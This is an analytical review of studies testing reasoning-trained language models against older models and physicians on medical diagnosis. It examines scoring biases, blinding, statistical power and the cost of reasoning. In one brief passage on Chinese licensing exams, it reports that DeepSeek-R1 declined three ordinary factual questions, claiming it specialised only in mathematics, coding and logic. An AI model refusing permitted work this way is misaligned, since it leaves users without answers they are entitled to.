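The second experiment used 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme. Two physicians scored the written reasoning on the R-IDEA scale, with almost perfect agreement (κ = 0.89), and gave o1-preview full marks on 78 of 80 answers.

Thorough write-ups score higher on R-IDEA, and models readily produce them, so the comparison with doctors makes o1-preview look better than it is. The gap between o1-preview and GPT-4 is more informative because GPT-4 also writes at length, but it may still reflect a change in how the model lays out an answer. R-IDEA also cannot distinguish o1-preview from any better model, because o1-preview already gets full marks nearly every time.

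The third experiment produced the largest gain and the study's most quoted figures. It used five vignettes about what to do next for a patient, and 25 physicians had helped develop the cases and their scoring. o1-preview answered each vignette three times. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between cases and respondents, it scored 41.0 percentage points higher than GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 28.7 to 53.4) and 48.4 points higher than doctors using conventional resources (38.3 to 58.5).

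*Enumeration Versus Reasoning* attributes much of this gap to the marking. One question, about a patient with unintended weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food, and unnecessary tests lose no points. A respondent who lists everything will therefore outscore one who names only the four things that matter. A question about antibiotics is an exception, since some wrong treatments earn nothing.

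This explains the doctors' low scores better than it explains GPT-4's. A doctor answering questions for a study is unlikely to type out 22 items, but that doesn't apply to GPT-4, which still scored only 42%. o1-preview may have written more than GPT-4, however. According to the same critique, the team used high reasoning effort and allowed up to 65,536 tokens of output. A fair comparison would use answers of equal length or deduct points for needless tests. Without one, the 41-point gap shows that o1-preview covers more of a checklist, but doesn't show that its judgement is better by that amount.

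The critique incorrectly describes the doctors in the earlier studies as having answered different cases, when they answered the same ones.

### Where o1-preview gained little

The NEJM Healer cases also have lists of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, conditions that could kill or seriously harm the patient if overlooked. The team measured what share of these each respondent named from the information available at triage, the first quick assessment on arrival. o1-preview named a median of 92%, but in a quarter of cases it named 62% or fewer. Its results were not significantly better than those of GPT-4, attendings or residents, so the study provides no good evidence of progress on the measure closest to patient safety. However, each group gave only 16 to 18 answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

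The fourth experiment used six vignettes from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. Researchers have never released them publicly, so that nobody can memorise the answers. o1-preview scored an estimated 4.4 points higher than GPT-4 (confidence interval −19.0 to 27.7, P = 0.7), but GPT-4 had already scored 92%, which left little room to improve. o1-preview also scored an estimated 20.2 points higher than doctors without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.055). It answered each case just once, and the two markers agreed only moderately (κ = 0.42).

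The fifth experiment was about probability, and is the nearest thing in the study to mathematics. The team gave o1-preview five primary care cases, 100 times each, and asked how likely a disease was before and after a test result. An earlier study had put the same questions to 553 clinicians, and an expert panel had worked out reference answers from published research. The correct way to update such an estimate is:

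post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of disease. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result points to the disease.

The table gives the median estimates, in per cent, for two of the cases. Cardiac ischaemia is a shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

| Estimate | Reference | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
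| Cardiac ischaemia, before test | 1–4.4 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after positive test | 2–11 | 10.9 | 68.7 | 70 |
| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1 | 15 | 25.6 | 20 |
| Urinary infection, after positive test | 0–8.3 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

For cardiac ischaemia, the reference answers imply a likelihood ratio between 2 and 3. o1-preview's estimates imply a ratio of about 2.3 and GPT-4's about 86, so GPT-4 treated a weak test as almost conclusive. For urinary infection, the clinicians and both models were badly wrong. o1-preview was closest to the reference before the test, and the clinicians were slightly closer than the models after a positive result. Both models put the chance of pneumonia before any test at about 70%, compared with a reference range of 25% to 42%.

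Overall, o1-preview did only modestly better than GPT-4 on these questions. The formula is trivial for a model that wins mathematics competitions, so its errors more likely came from incorrect information about the diseases and tests. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning cannot make up for faulty medical knowledge.

### Emergency department patients

The first five experiments used cases that somebody had written and tidied, which is an obvious objection to them. For the sixth, the team used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all of whom the hospital had admitted to a general ward or intensive care. Ticong reports that the team did not preprocess the records. Adam Rodman, a senior author, had expected the model to do poorly.

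o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians each gave up to five possible diagnoses for every patient at three points. At triage they saw little more than the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and nurse's note. At the second point they also had the emergency doctor's notes, blood tests and scan reports, and at the third they had the notes of the team that admitted the patient. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom the list contained an exact or very close diagnosis.

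| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, while the two physicians diagnosed 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over Physician 1 had shrunk to two patients, and the study found significant differences only at the first two points. Brodeur and colleagues report that o1 also outperformed GPT-4o overall. Unfortunately, they show GPT-4o's results only in a bar chart and give no percentages in the text, even though GPT-4o is a much closer match for o1 than the original GPT-4 is.

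In an interview for DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026), Brodeur said the physicians' results converged with the model's as more information became available. Part of the reason may be that the later notes nearly give the diagnosis. By the time the retired teacher with endocarditis reached a ward, a doctor would probably have typed "suspected endocarditis" into her record, which any reader could copy. The triage result is therefore the study's best evidence that o1 can reach a diagnosis itself, though the triage record also included a presumptive diagnosis.

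### Blinding and agreement between raters

Two internal medicine physicians on the team read each patient's full record, including later visits, to settle the correct diagnosis, then scored all the lists on the Bond scale. Both were also authors of the study, so it was important that they not know which lists came from a model. The team used software to extract the diagnoses, spell out abbreviations and cut every list to five, which removed most stylistic clues to the source. An emergency physician compared 100 of the converted lists with the originals and found one serious error, which the team corrected.

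To test the blinding, the two raters also guessed the source of each list. One answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of the lists and the other for 83.6%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, and it clearly did for most lists, but the second rater identified the source correctly for 15.2%. If that is a share of all the lists, as it appears to be, this rater guessed on about one list in six and was right on more than nine in ten of those guesses. Some lists evidently still had a recognisable style. This could have biased the ratings, though probably not enough to produce the whole gap at triage.

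The raters gave identical scores to 54% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.51. With so few identical scores, a kappa that high is very unlikely unless it was weighted to give partial credit for close scores, so most of the disagreements were probably small. A disagreement between 4 and 5 doesn't affect the results, because both count as success, but one between 3 and 4 does. The raters settled their disagreements by discussion. With 76 patients, o1's 67.1% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, before allowing for disagreement between raters.

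### Doctors' objections to the emergency result

The two physicians in the experiment practised internal medicine, which deals with adult illness and mostly takes over once a patient has been admitted. Many headlines wrongly reported that AI had beaten emergency doctors. NPR's report, which WRVO carried as *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), now has a correction to its headline on this point.

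Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, made the fullest case against the headlines in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (Panthagani, 2026). Panthagani notes that the internists fell behind o1 at the two stages that emergency doctors normally handle but kept up with it at admission, which is internists' own job. Emergency doctors might have done better at triage, but the study did not test any. Two physicians are also too few to represent a profession, and their scores at admission differed by nine points, three times o1's lead over the better of them.

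Panthagani's more important objection is that the task doesn't match an emergency doctor's first aim, which is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. A sensible doctor allowed only five guesses for a patient with chest pain will list heart attack and other emergencies and leave out heartburn. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list scores badly even though the doctor did the right thing. Panthagani suggests instead measuring how often a model misses deadly conditions. The study did something like this with the cannot-miss diagnoses in the teaching cases, where o1-preview had no significant advantage, but not for the real patients.

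Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and accept that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. The sample also included only patients ill enough for admission, so the experiment did not test how o1 would handle the many people whom an emergency department rightly sends home.

Other researchers raised further problems in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study did not analyse which patients o1 got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among older people, those who speak little English or those with unusual symptoms, which a good average would hide. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a rival project to build an open medical model, noted that o1 worked only from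 text, with no images, heart tracing or patient in front of it. The physicians had the same restriction, but it puts doctors at a greater disadvantage than a language model.

Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh, who edits a journal with the senior authors, was more positive and thought such systems were starting to look like useful tools for a second opinion. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, quotes Rodman similarly describing "a second set of eyes" that could spot when a doctor is going wrong. Vox's *A major new study found AI outperformed doctors in ER diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rodman told reporters he felt "a little bit queasy" about how people might use the results. According to WRVO, he also doubted that o1 would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

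### Could o1 have memorised the answers?

The published CPCs and their diagnoses might have been in o1-preview's training text. To check, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.59).

This comparison is weak evidence against contamination, because the percentages imply 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones. With so few later cases, the data are compatible with o1-preview scoring anywhere from 10 points lower to more than 20 points higher on the earlier cases. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that the result makes contamination unlikely but cannot rule it out, and that only a study of new patients could do so. Still, o1-preview's 73.5%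 on the later cases, which it could not have read in training, is a strong result.

Memorisation cannot explain the results on the emergency department records or the landmark vignettes, because both were private. The vignettes also showed no clear gain for o1-preview over GPT-4. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning* treats it as significant that the gain was missing on private cases, but GPT-4's score of 92% is enough to explain this, because it left little room for improvement.

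According to the same critique, long lists also inflate the Bond scores, because a list of any length gets full credit if it includes the right diagnosis. This seems less convincing for the comparison between models, because in the three examples the team gave of o1-preview succeeding where GPT-4 failed, o1-preview's lists had seven or eight entries and GPT-4's had nine or ten. In the emergency department experiment, all lists were limited to five entries.

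### From "superhuman" to "eclipsed most benchmarks"

The conclusions became more modest between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint's abstract, the team claimed "superhuman performance on general medical diagnostic and management reasoning". In *Science*, they concluded that language models had "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning" and called for trials with real patients. The new wording is much easier to defend, because a model can get near-perfect scores on a test without being better than doctors at the job. Brodeur told DHI that models now score so high on current benchmarks that the benchmarks can't measure further improvement.

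The published abstract still overstates the results in saying that the model outperformed the physician baselines in all experiments. Its lead over physicians was not statistically significant for the cannot-miss diagnoses or the landmark vignettes, and one physician performed practically as well as o1 at admission. The team lists the lack of robust gains over earlier models on the first two as a limitation, but not the lack of a significant lead over physicians.

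### Whether reasoning training made the difference

Brodeur and colleagues set out to measure how well o1 performed rather than to explain why. o1-preview came out more than a year after GPT-4 and differed from it in much besides reasoning training, including its training data. The models compared in the emergency department, o1 and GPT-4o, are more closely matched, but they also differ in undisclosed ways. No experiment varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the model the same.

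The results give only weak evidence about why o1-preview did better. It avoided GPT-4's fixation on eosinophils and did not overreact to a heart test that gives only weak evidence, which fits the idea that it had learned to check its first impressions. But the largest gains came on scales that reward complete answers, and any training that makes a model more thorough could have produced those. Greater knowledge may also have helped. In another of the team's examples, the patient had anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis, a rare autoimmune disease that GPT-4 left off its list and o1-preview put first. o1-preview may have reasoned its way to that diagnosis or been trained on more text about the disease.

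## Comparisons of related models with and without reasoning training

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1, or one model with its reasoning on and off, isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing o1 with GPT-4. The reasoning version usually does better in these closer comparisons, but often by only a few points, and most of the studies are too small to rule out chance.

### How well the pairs match

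V3 and R1 share a base model, so they have the same size and pretraining text, but V3 also had some reasoning training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used an internal R1 model, presumably an early version, to help produce V3's fine-tuning examples in mathematics, programming and logic. The internal model's answers were accurate but too long and poorly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained specialist models to combine that model's reflection and checking with a more concise style, and fine-tuned V3 on their best answers. DeepSeek then trained V3 with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it also used for R1.

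V3 scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, so its reasoning training probably had a considerable effect. Comparing V3 with R1 measures the effect of adding a lot more reasoning training to a model that already had a little, so it is likely to understate the full effect. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's fine-tuning also reused some of V3's examples of ordinary writing and question answering, which makes the two models more alike outside reasoning.

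Comparing one model with reasoning turned on and off does not measure any improvement that the training made to its immediate answers. The comparison can also exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, because a model that was always trained to reason first may do unusually badly when it has to answer immediately.

### V3 and R1 on patient cases

Sarah Sandmann, Julian Varghese and colleagues tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on 125 cases of common and rare diseases for a paper in *Nature Medicine*. According to its abstract, which appears in the Institut für Medical Data Science's *Nature Medicine Publikation* (2025), the DeepSeek models did as well as proprietary models such as GPT-4o, and sometimes better. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, cite the study as finding that R1, the model with reasoning training,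 did not significantly outperform V3. They report that 60% of R1's diagnoses in the study were fully correct.

Yang and colleagues' own study used real admission notes from ten Chinese hospitals. The team removed the diagnoses, translated the rest into English and excluded three flawed notes, leaving 47 from 14 specialties. Two specialists checked each original diagnosis without seeing what happened to the patient later, and the checked version became the reference answer. Pairs of specialists then marked the models' diagnoses without knowing which model had written them, and agreed very closely with each other (κ = 0.90).

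| Provider | General model, fully correct of 47 | Reasoning model, fully correct of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 28 | R1: 30 |
| OpenAI, through ChatGPT | GPT-4o: 25 | o3-mini: 26 |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft Copilot | GPT-4o: 21 | GPT-4o-reasoning: 30 |

R1 and GPT-4o-reasoning shared the highest score, 64%. The small model o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini with more reasoning effort, was the exception to the pattern and did no better than GPT-4o. The differences across all seven models were not statistically significant (P = 0.14).

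Only the DeepSeek pair, V3 and R1, is well matched. o3-mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o, and "GPT-4o-reasoning" is the study's name for a Copilot setting. OpenAI never released a model by that name, so Copilot may have been sending the notes to a separate reasoning model such as o1. GPT-4o diagnosed 25 patients correctly through ChatGPT and 21 through Copilot. That difference is twice the gap between V3 and R1, and it reflects only the different interface and the randomness in the model's answers.

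Full marks required a complete diagnosis, which partly explains the low scores. An answer that identified acute heart failure but did not mention the patient's high blood pressure got half marks. Of the 136 half marks, 67 were for incomplete diagnoses and 44 were for claiming more than the evidence supported, such as naming a specific type of ovarian tumour when the notes established only that it was benign. All the answers that scored zero were errors of inference, not the result of misreading the note or inventing findings.

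Reasoning versions had a clearer advantage in answering questions about discharge summaries. Yang and colleagues asked 12 questions about each of 50 summaries. GPT-4o-reasoning answered 92.5% correctly and R1 90.8%, both significantly more than GPT-4o through either interface. The gap was widest on the two questions that required inference, about urgent treatment needs and possible errors in the record. GPT-4o-reasoning got 87% of these right, compared with 58% for GPT-4o on Copilot. The checking that models learn from reasoning training might be expected to help them find errors in a record.

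### How large a difference 47 patients could reveal

An approximate 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n cases is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

R1's accuracy was 30/47, or 63.8%, so its true accuracy on similar patients is estimated to lie between about 50% and 78%. The interval for V3 is 46% to 74%.

Researchers can also work out in advance how many cases they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, on separate groups of patients, each group needs about:

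n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the true accuracies were 64% and 54%, a study would need 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.2484) / 0.01, or about 375, patients per group. With 47 per group, it would miss that ten-point difference about five times in six. Detecting a four-point difference, 64% against 60%, would take about 2,300 patients per group.

Yang and colleagues gave every model the same notes. This paired design can require far fewer cases than testing each model on different notes. Cases that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better, so the comparison depends on the discordant cases, which only one model gets right. If the models were equally good, each discordant case would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

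The saving from pairing depends on how often the models are right or wrong on the same cases. Suppose that only the first model is right on 15% of cases and only the second on 5%, again a ten-point difference. A study in which both models diagnose every patient would then need about 155 patients. If the models' errors were unrelated, there would be many more cases that only one model got right by chance, and the study would need about 380. V3 and R1 have the same base model and probably share many errors, so pairing should help.

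R1's two-patient lead would not be statistically significant even in a paired test. The split most favourable to R1 would be two discordant cases, both in its favour, which gives P = 0.5. In the Copilot pair, GPT-4o-reasoning's nine-patient lead would be significant in an exact McNemar test if GPT-4o was right and GPT-4o-reasoning wrong on no more than four patients. But testing only this pair would mean choosing the largest of several gaps after seeing the results, and no split would be significant after a standard correction for all 21 possible pairs among the seven models.

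Yang and colleagues accurately describe the reasoning models' advantage as marginal and not significant, but this does not show that reasoning training has no effect on diagnosis. If V3 and R1 had diagnosed separate groups of patients, the interval for their difference would run from about 15 points in V3's favour to 24 in R1's. Pairing the results by case would probably narrow the interval, but not to a point or two. To show that two models are practically equal, researchers would first have to choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, perhaps five points, and then collect enough cases for the whole interval to fit within that margin in either direction. None of these studies has nearly enough cases to do this.

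### V3 and R1 on Chinese examinations

Examinations have many more questions than most hospital studies have patients. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and V3 on the 600 multiple-choice questions of China's 2021 medical licensing examination. R1 answered 96% correctly and V3 93%, a significant difference (P = 0.02). R1 did not answer three factual questions, replying that it specialised in mathematics, coding and logic. Wang and colleagues excluded these from R1's score, which would fall to 95.5% if they were counted as errors.

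On the 149 questions that asked for a diagnosis, R1 scored 98% (three errors) and V3 scored 95.3% (seven errors). With only seven V3 errors, the improvement would have been significant in an exact paired test only if R1 had correctly answered at least six of the questions V3 missed and made no new errors. On the 78 treatment questions, R1 got 72 right and V3 got 70.

DeepSeek R1 and V3 scored almost the same on a second examination, for doctors seeking promotion in cardiology. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT 4o, and ChatGPT o1*, found that R1 answered 281 of 300 single-answer questions correctly and V3 answered 279 (P = 0.74). The last part of the test was much harder. Its 98 questions were set in simulated cases, could have any number of correct options, and gave marks for partly correct answers. R1 scored 64.3 out of 98 on this part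 and V3 scored 64.6. Because V3's score left plenty of room for improvement, this result is stronger evidence against a large benefit from reasoning training than the near-perfect single-answer scores are.

OpenAI's reasoning models did no better than GPT-4o in either study. On the licensing examination, GPT-4o scored 75.3% and o1 pro 75%, and on the first 300 cardiology questions GPT-4o scored 73.3% and o1 69%. Language probably accounted for some of the errors, since GPT-4o's licensing score rose to 83.5% when Wang and colleagues translated the questions into English.

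By contrast, the largest examination study, *From algorithms to operating room*, found that R1 significantly outperformed V3 on clinical scenarios and on questions that required several steps of reasoning, where reasoning training should help. The study used 5,647 questions from China's examination for attending anaesthetists. However, V3 scored only 54.7% on the questions without a scenario, less than the much older GPT-3.5 at 57.2%. This is hard to reconcile with V3's 93% in the other two examinations. Unless the anaesthesia questions were exceptionally hard for V3, the researchers may have made a mistake in running it or marking its answers, which would exaggerate R1's lead.

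### Turning reasoning on and off

Of these tests, *MamaReason* (2026) most cleanly separates the effect of writing out reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. It used 217 pairs of diagnostic cases, each an original and an altered version, and gave credit only if the model diagnosed both correctly. A model that had learned from worked examples alone scored 52.1% when it answered directly and 60.8% when it could write out its reasoning up to a limit. A version with reinforcement learning scored 63.6% under the same limit. Writing out the reasoning added 8.7 points, or 19 pairs, and reinforcement learning added another 2.8 points, or six pairs. The two versions were equally accurate on the altered cases, so the benefit of reinforcement learning came from the originals.

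Results for commercial models vary with the model and the task. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) tested two models on a range of psychiatric tasks with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 81.5% to 83.7%, while the average for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 77.6% to 77.5%. Gemini's average does not show that thinking raised its diagnosis score from 78% to 85% and lowered its score on a set of general mental health questions from 83.5% to 79.3%.

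*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2's Instant and Thinking modes on 193 questions from a British examination for hospital doctors. Each mode answered every question three times, and a question counted as correct if the mode got it right at least twice. Both modes were correct on the same 183 questions and wrong on the same three. Of the other seven, only Thinking was correct on six and only Instant on one. If the modes were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (P = 0.125), so the difference was not statistically significant.

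When every attempt was counted, Instant gave 30 wrong answers out of 579 and Thinking gave 16. The difference was significant in an analysis that allowed for the repeated questions (P = 0.014). Thinking was more consistent on questions that Instant sometimes got wrong, a difference that the two-out-of-three rule had largely hidden. A doctor normally asks once, so the number of wrong answers per attempt is arguably the more useful measure. OpenAI does not disclose how the two modes differ internally, so they may differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

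Reasoning doesn't always make answers more consistent. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL on medical images and found their output less consistent with thinking mode on. *PsychiatryBench* and Diyasena and colleagues instead used text, in which someone had already described the findings for the model.

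In radiology, o3's lead over GPT-4o was much smaller on real clinical cases than on teaching cases. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* scored o3 at 1.14 and GPT-4o at 0.81 on teaching cases with selected images, but at 0.79 and 0.77 on real clinical cases. A newer Gemini model with thinking also beat an older one without it on the teaching cases, but scored slightly lower on the real ones. These pairs are only roughly matched, but the results suggest that a benefit measured on well-prepared cases may not carry over to hospital practice.

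### How much reasoning is enough

Some researchers have varied the amount of reasoning instead of removing it. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of GPT-5 on 260 questions about eye disease. The questions are behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have memorised them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

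| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.7 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

With reasoning effort raised from low to high, the largest model answered four more questions correctly and the smallest answered 15 more. Model size mattered more than effort, since GPT-5-mini at low effort easily beat GPT-5-nano at high effort. The study can't show how much reasoning helped overall, because the team dropped the minimal setting, at which the models produced no reasoning tokens, after it scored worst in a 26-question trial.

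Smaller models also gained most in a study by Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models and small models trained to imitate R1 on 15 sets of 200 medical questions, and varied the limit on reasoning from zero tokens upwards. Reasoning improved accuracy by 15% to 20% in the smaller models and 5% to 10% in the larger ones. Most of the gain came within the first 256 tokens, with little more after 512.

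The results for the R1 imitators probably overstate the benefit. Bi and colleagues had each model write its full reasoning trace, then cut the trace off at the limit or removed it entirely. These models were trained to answer only after reasoning, so an empty trace did not match their training. The Qwen3 models, which have a built-in direct mode, generally did better without reasoning. The team's fitted formula is also unreliable. As printed, it implies that the first 256 tokens raise accuracy by 44 points, more than twice the largest gain the team reports.

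Other studies of Qwen models found even less benefit. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), turning thinking on slightly improved accuracy on two sets of examination questions. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), thinking often made Qwen3 models less accurate, and did not help them, at assigning the correct standard code to German tumour diagnoses, which mostly requires knowing which code belongs to which disease.

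The benefit may also depend on whether a model has been trained to reason about medicine. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes separate thinking and non-thinking models built from Google's Gemma 4. On the hard part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations that graders mark against criteria written by doctors, Gemma's thinking mode scored only 0.85 points higher than its direct mode. After medical training, the thinking model scored 9.61 points higher than the non-thinking one. On four multiple-choice tests, medical training hardly changed the thinking model's scores but raised the non-thinking model's by up to 2.5 points. HealthBench measures much besides diagnosis, including whether a model asks for missing context, and the two KMed models were trained separately. Even so, the contrast suggests that multiple-choice tests may miss much of the benefit of reasoning.

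### Asking for reasoning is not the same as training it

Prompting a general model to reason step by step doesn't train it as reinforcement learning does, but it can still help a weak model. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, GPT-3.5 answered 31% of diagnostic questions correctly without such a prompt and 46% with it. It did no better than this when told to imitate a doctor's methods, and it scored 38% when told to form a differential diagnosis first.

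In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Prompting the model to reason, rather than answer directly, lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%. The prompt turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into correct ones. An imbalance this large across so many changed answers is very unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, MedGemma correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and its antidote, atropine, but after further reasoning it answered neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

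However, Sadanandan and Behzadan limited each response to 256 tokens and marked it wrong if their program could not find an answer in it. A model that was still reasoning at the limit would have failed even if it was about to reach the correct answer. By comparison, HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning averaged 712 tokens. In another test, they skipped the written response and picked the option letter to which MedGemma gave the highest probability, which raised its score to 51.8%. They accept that the difference partly reflects problems in extracting answers. The experiment is good evidence against adding "think step by step" to every medical prompt, but it provides little evidence about models trained to reason at length.

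In *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, such a prompt significantly improved general models' detection of surgical complications, but the gains for reasoning models were marginal and not significant.

### What the extra reasoning costs

Xue and colleagues recorded the cost of running the cardiology examination on a commercial service. R1 cost about 2.6 times as much as V3 (¥1.78 against ¥0.68). It produced roughly twice as many output tokens (48,575 against 22,530), and the service charged twice as much for each.

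R1 probably cost more than the recorded figure. Its recorded output averages only 122 tokens per question, including the explanation that the prompt requested, which is implausibly short for a model whose reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens. The count may have left out the reasoning, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated token use. At 1,000 tokens per question, R1 would have cost 11 times as much as V3, but still only about ¥7.4 (one US dollar) for all 398 questions.

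Switching to a newer model can improve accuracy more cheaply than adding reasoning. Antaki and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini at low effort matched the 92.7% accuracy of o1 at high effort and cost less. They considered this the best compromise between accuracy and cost among the GPT-5 settings.

The delay from reasoning may matter more than its price. In the tumour-coding study, Qwen3 took between 8 and 37 seconds per question with thinking on, more than 100 times as long as with it off, and the researchers ran that mode on only a tenth of their test data. A doctor could easily wait half a minute for help with one difficult patient, but a hospital checking every new record would face that delay thousands of times a day.

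## Benchmarks of published and textbook cases across many models

Most matched comparisons involve two models and too few patients. Broad benchmarks test many models on the same cases, so readers can compare the size of the reasoning models' lead with that of other differences. In the two benchmarks that score the stages of diagnosis separately, accuracy varies more between stages than between models.

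### Twenty-one models on 29 textbook cases

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 teaching vignettes from the website of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette describes a patient and asks a series of select-all-that-apply questions about differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous clinical reasoning. Every model completed each vignette three times and could see its earlier answers. A model that failed the differential still received the information for the next stage, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study.

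Rao and colleagues devised the PrIME-LLM score to sum up each model in one number. They plot its accuracy in the five areas on a radar chart, which has five axes spaced evenly around a centre, and join the points into a pentagon. The score is the pentagon's area divided by the area for a perfect model. The triangle between two neighbouring axes has an area proportional to the product of the two accuracies, so the score works out as:

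PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Here a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies, in order around the chart.

The team intended the score to favour balanced models, but it barely does. A model with accuracies of 0.75, 0.80, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, which is weakest at differential diagnosis, scores 0.74, the same as a model with its average accuracy, 0.86, in every area. An uneven model can even score higher than a balanced one with the same average. Accuracies of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.65, while 0.8 in every area gives 0.64.

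In practice, a model's PrIME-LLM score is close to the square of its average accuracy. Squaring widens the range across models from 0.81–0.90 for accuracy to 0.64–0.78 for PrIME-LLM, but it barely changes their order (rank correlation 0.98).

Reasoning models had an average PrIME-LLM score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for other models. In a regression on individual questions that adjusted for question type and the patient's age and sex, reasoning models were 4 percentage points more accurate. Accuracy varied much more by question type and was about 21 points higher for final diagnosis than for differential diagnosis.

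Even the 4-point difference may not come from reasoning training. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and the Gemini 3 models, are all in the reasoning group, so the comparison partly reflects the models' age. Rao and colleagues report a very small P value for the difference in PrIME-LLM scores, but they counted three runs of the same model as three independent results, when the study compares only 11 models with 10.

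They also left optional reasoning settings off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus reason at length only if the user turns that setting on, so they counted both as reasoning models even though the two answered directly. This would hide some of the benefit of reasoning, whereas the difference in age between the models would exaggerate it.

GPT-4.5, a general model that OpenAI released in February 2025, is the clearest exception to the group result. It finished in the top cluster with GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and two Gemini 3 models, and many of the differences among these six were not significant. A general model with enough medical knowledge can evidently perform about as well on textbook cases as models trained to reason.

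### Why nearly every differential counted as a failure

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but less than 40% of the final diagnosis questions. Mass General Brigham described the first result as a failure to produce "an appropriate differential diagnosis", and added that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. The final diagnosis figures differ because they come from different ways of marking.

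Any departure from the answer key counts as a failure. If the retired teacher's case offered six conditions and a model's only error was ruling out tuberculosis, the model would fail the question, though it would score 83% with partial credit. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models*, a physician's commentary on the study, reports about 75% accuracy on the differential questions, compared with 85% to 95% for final diagnosis and management.

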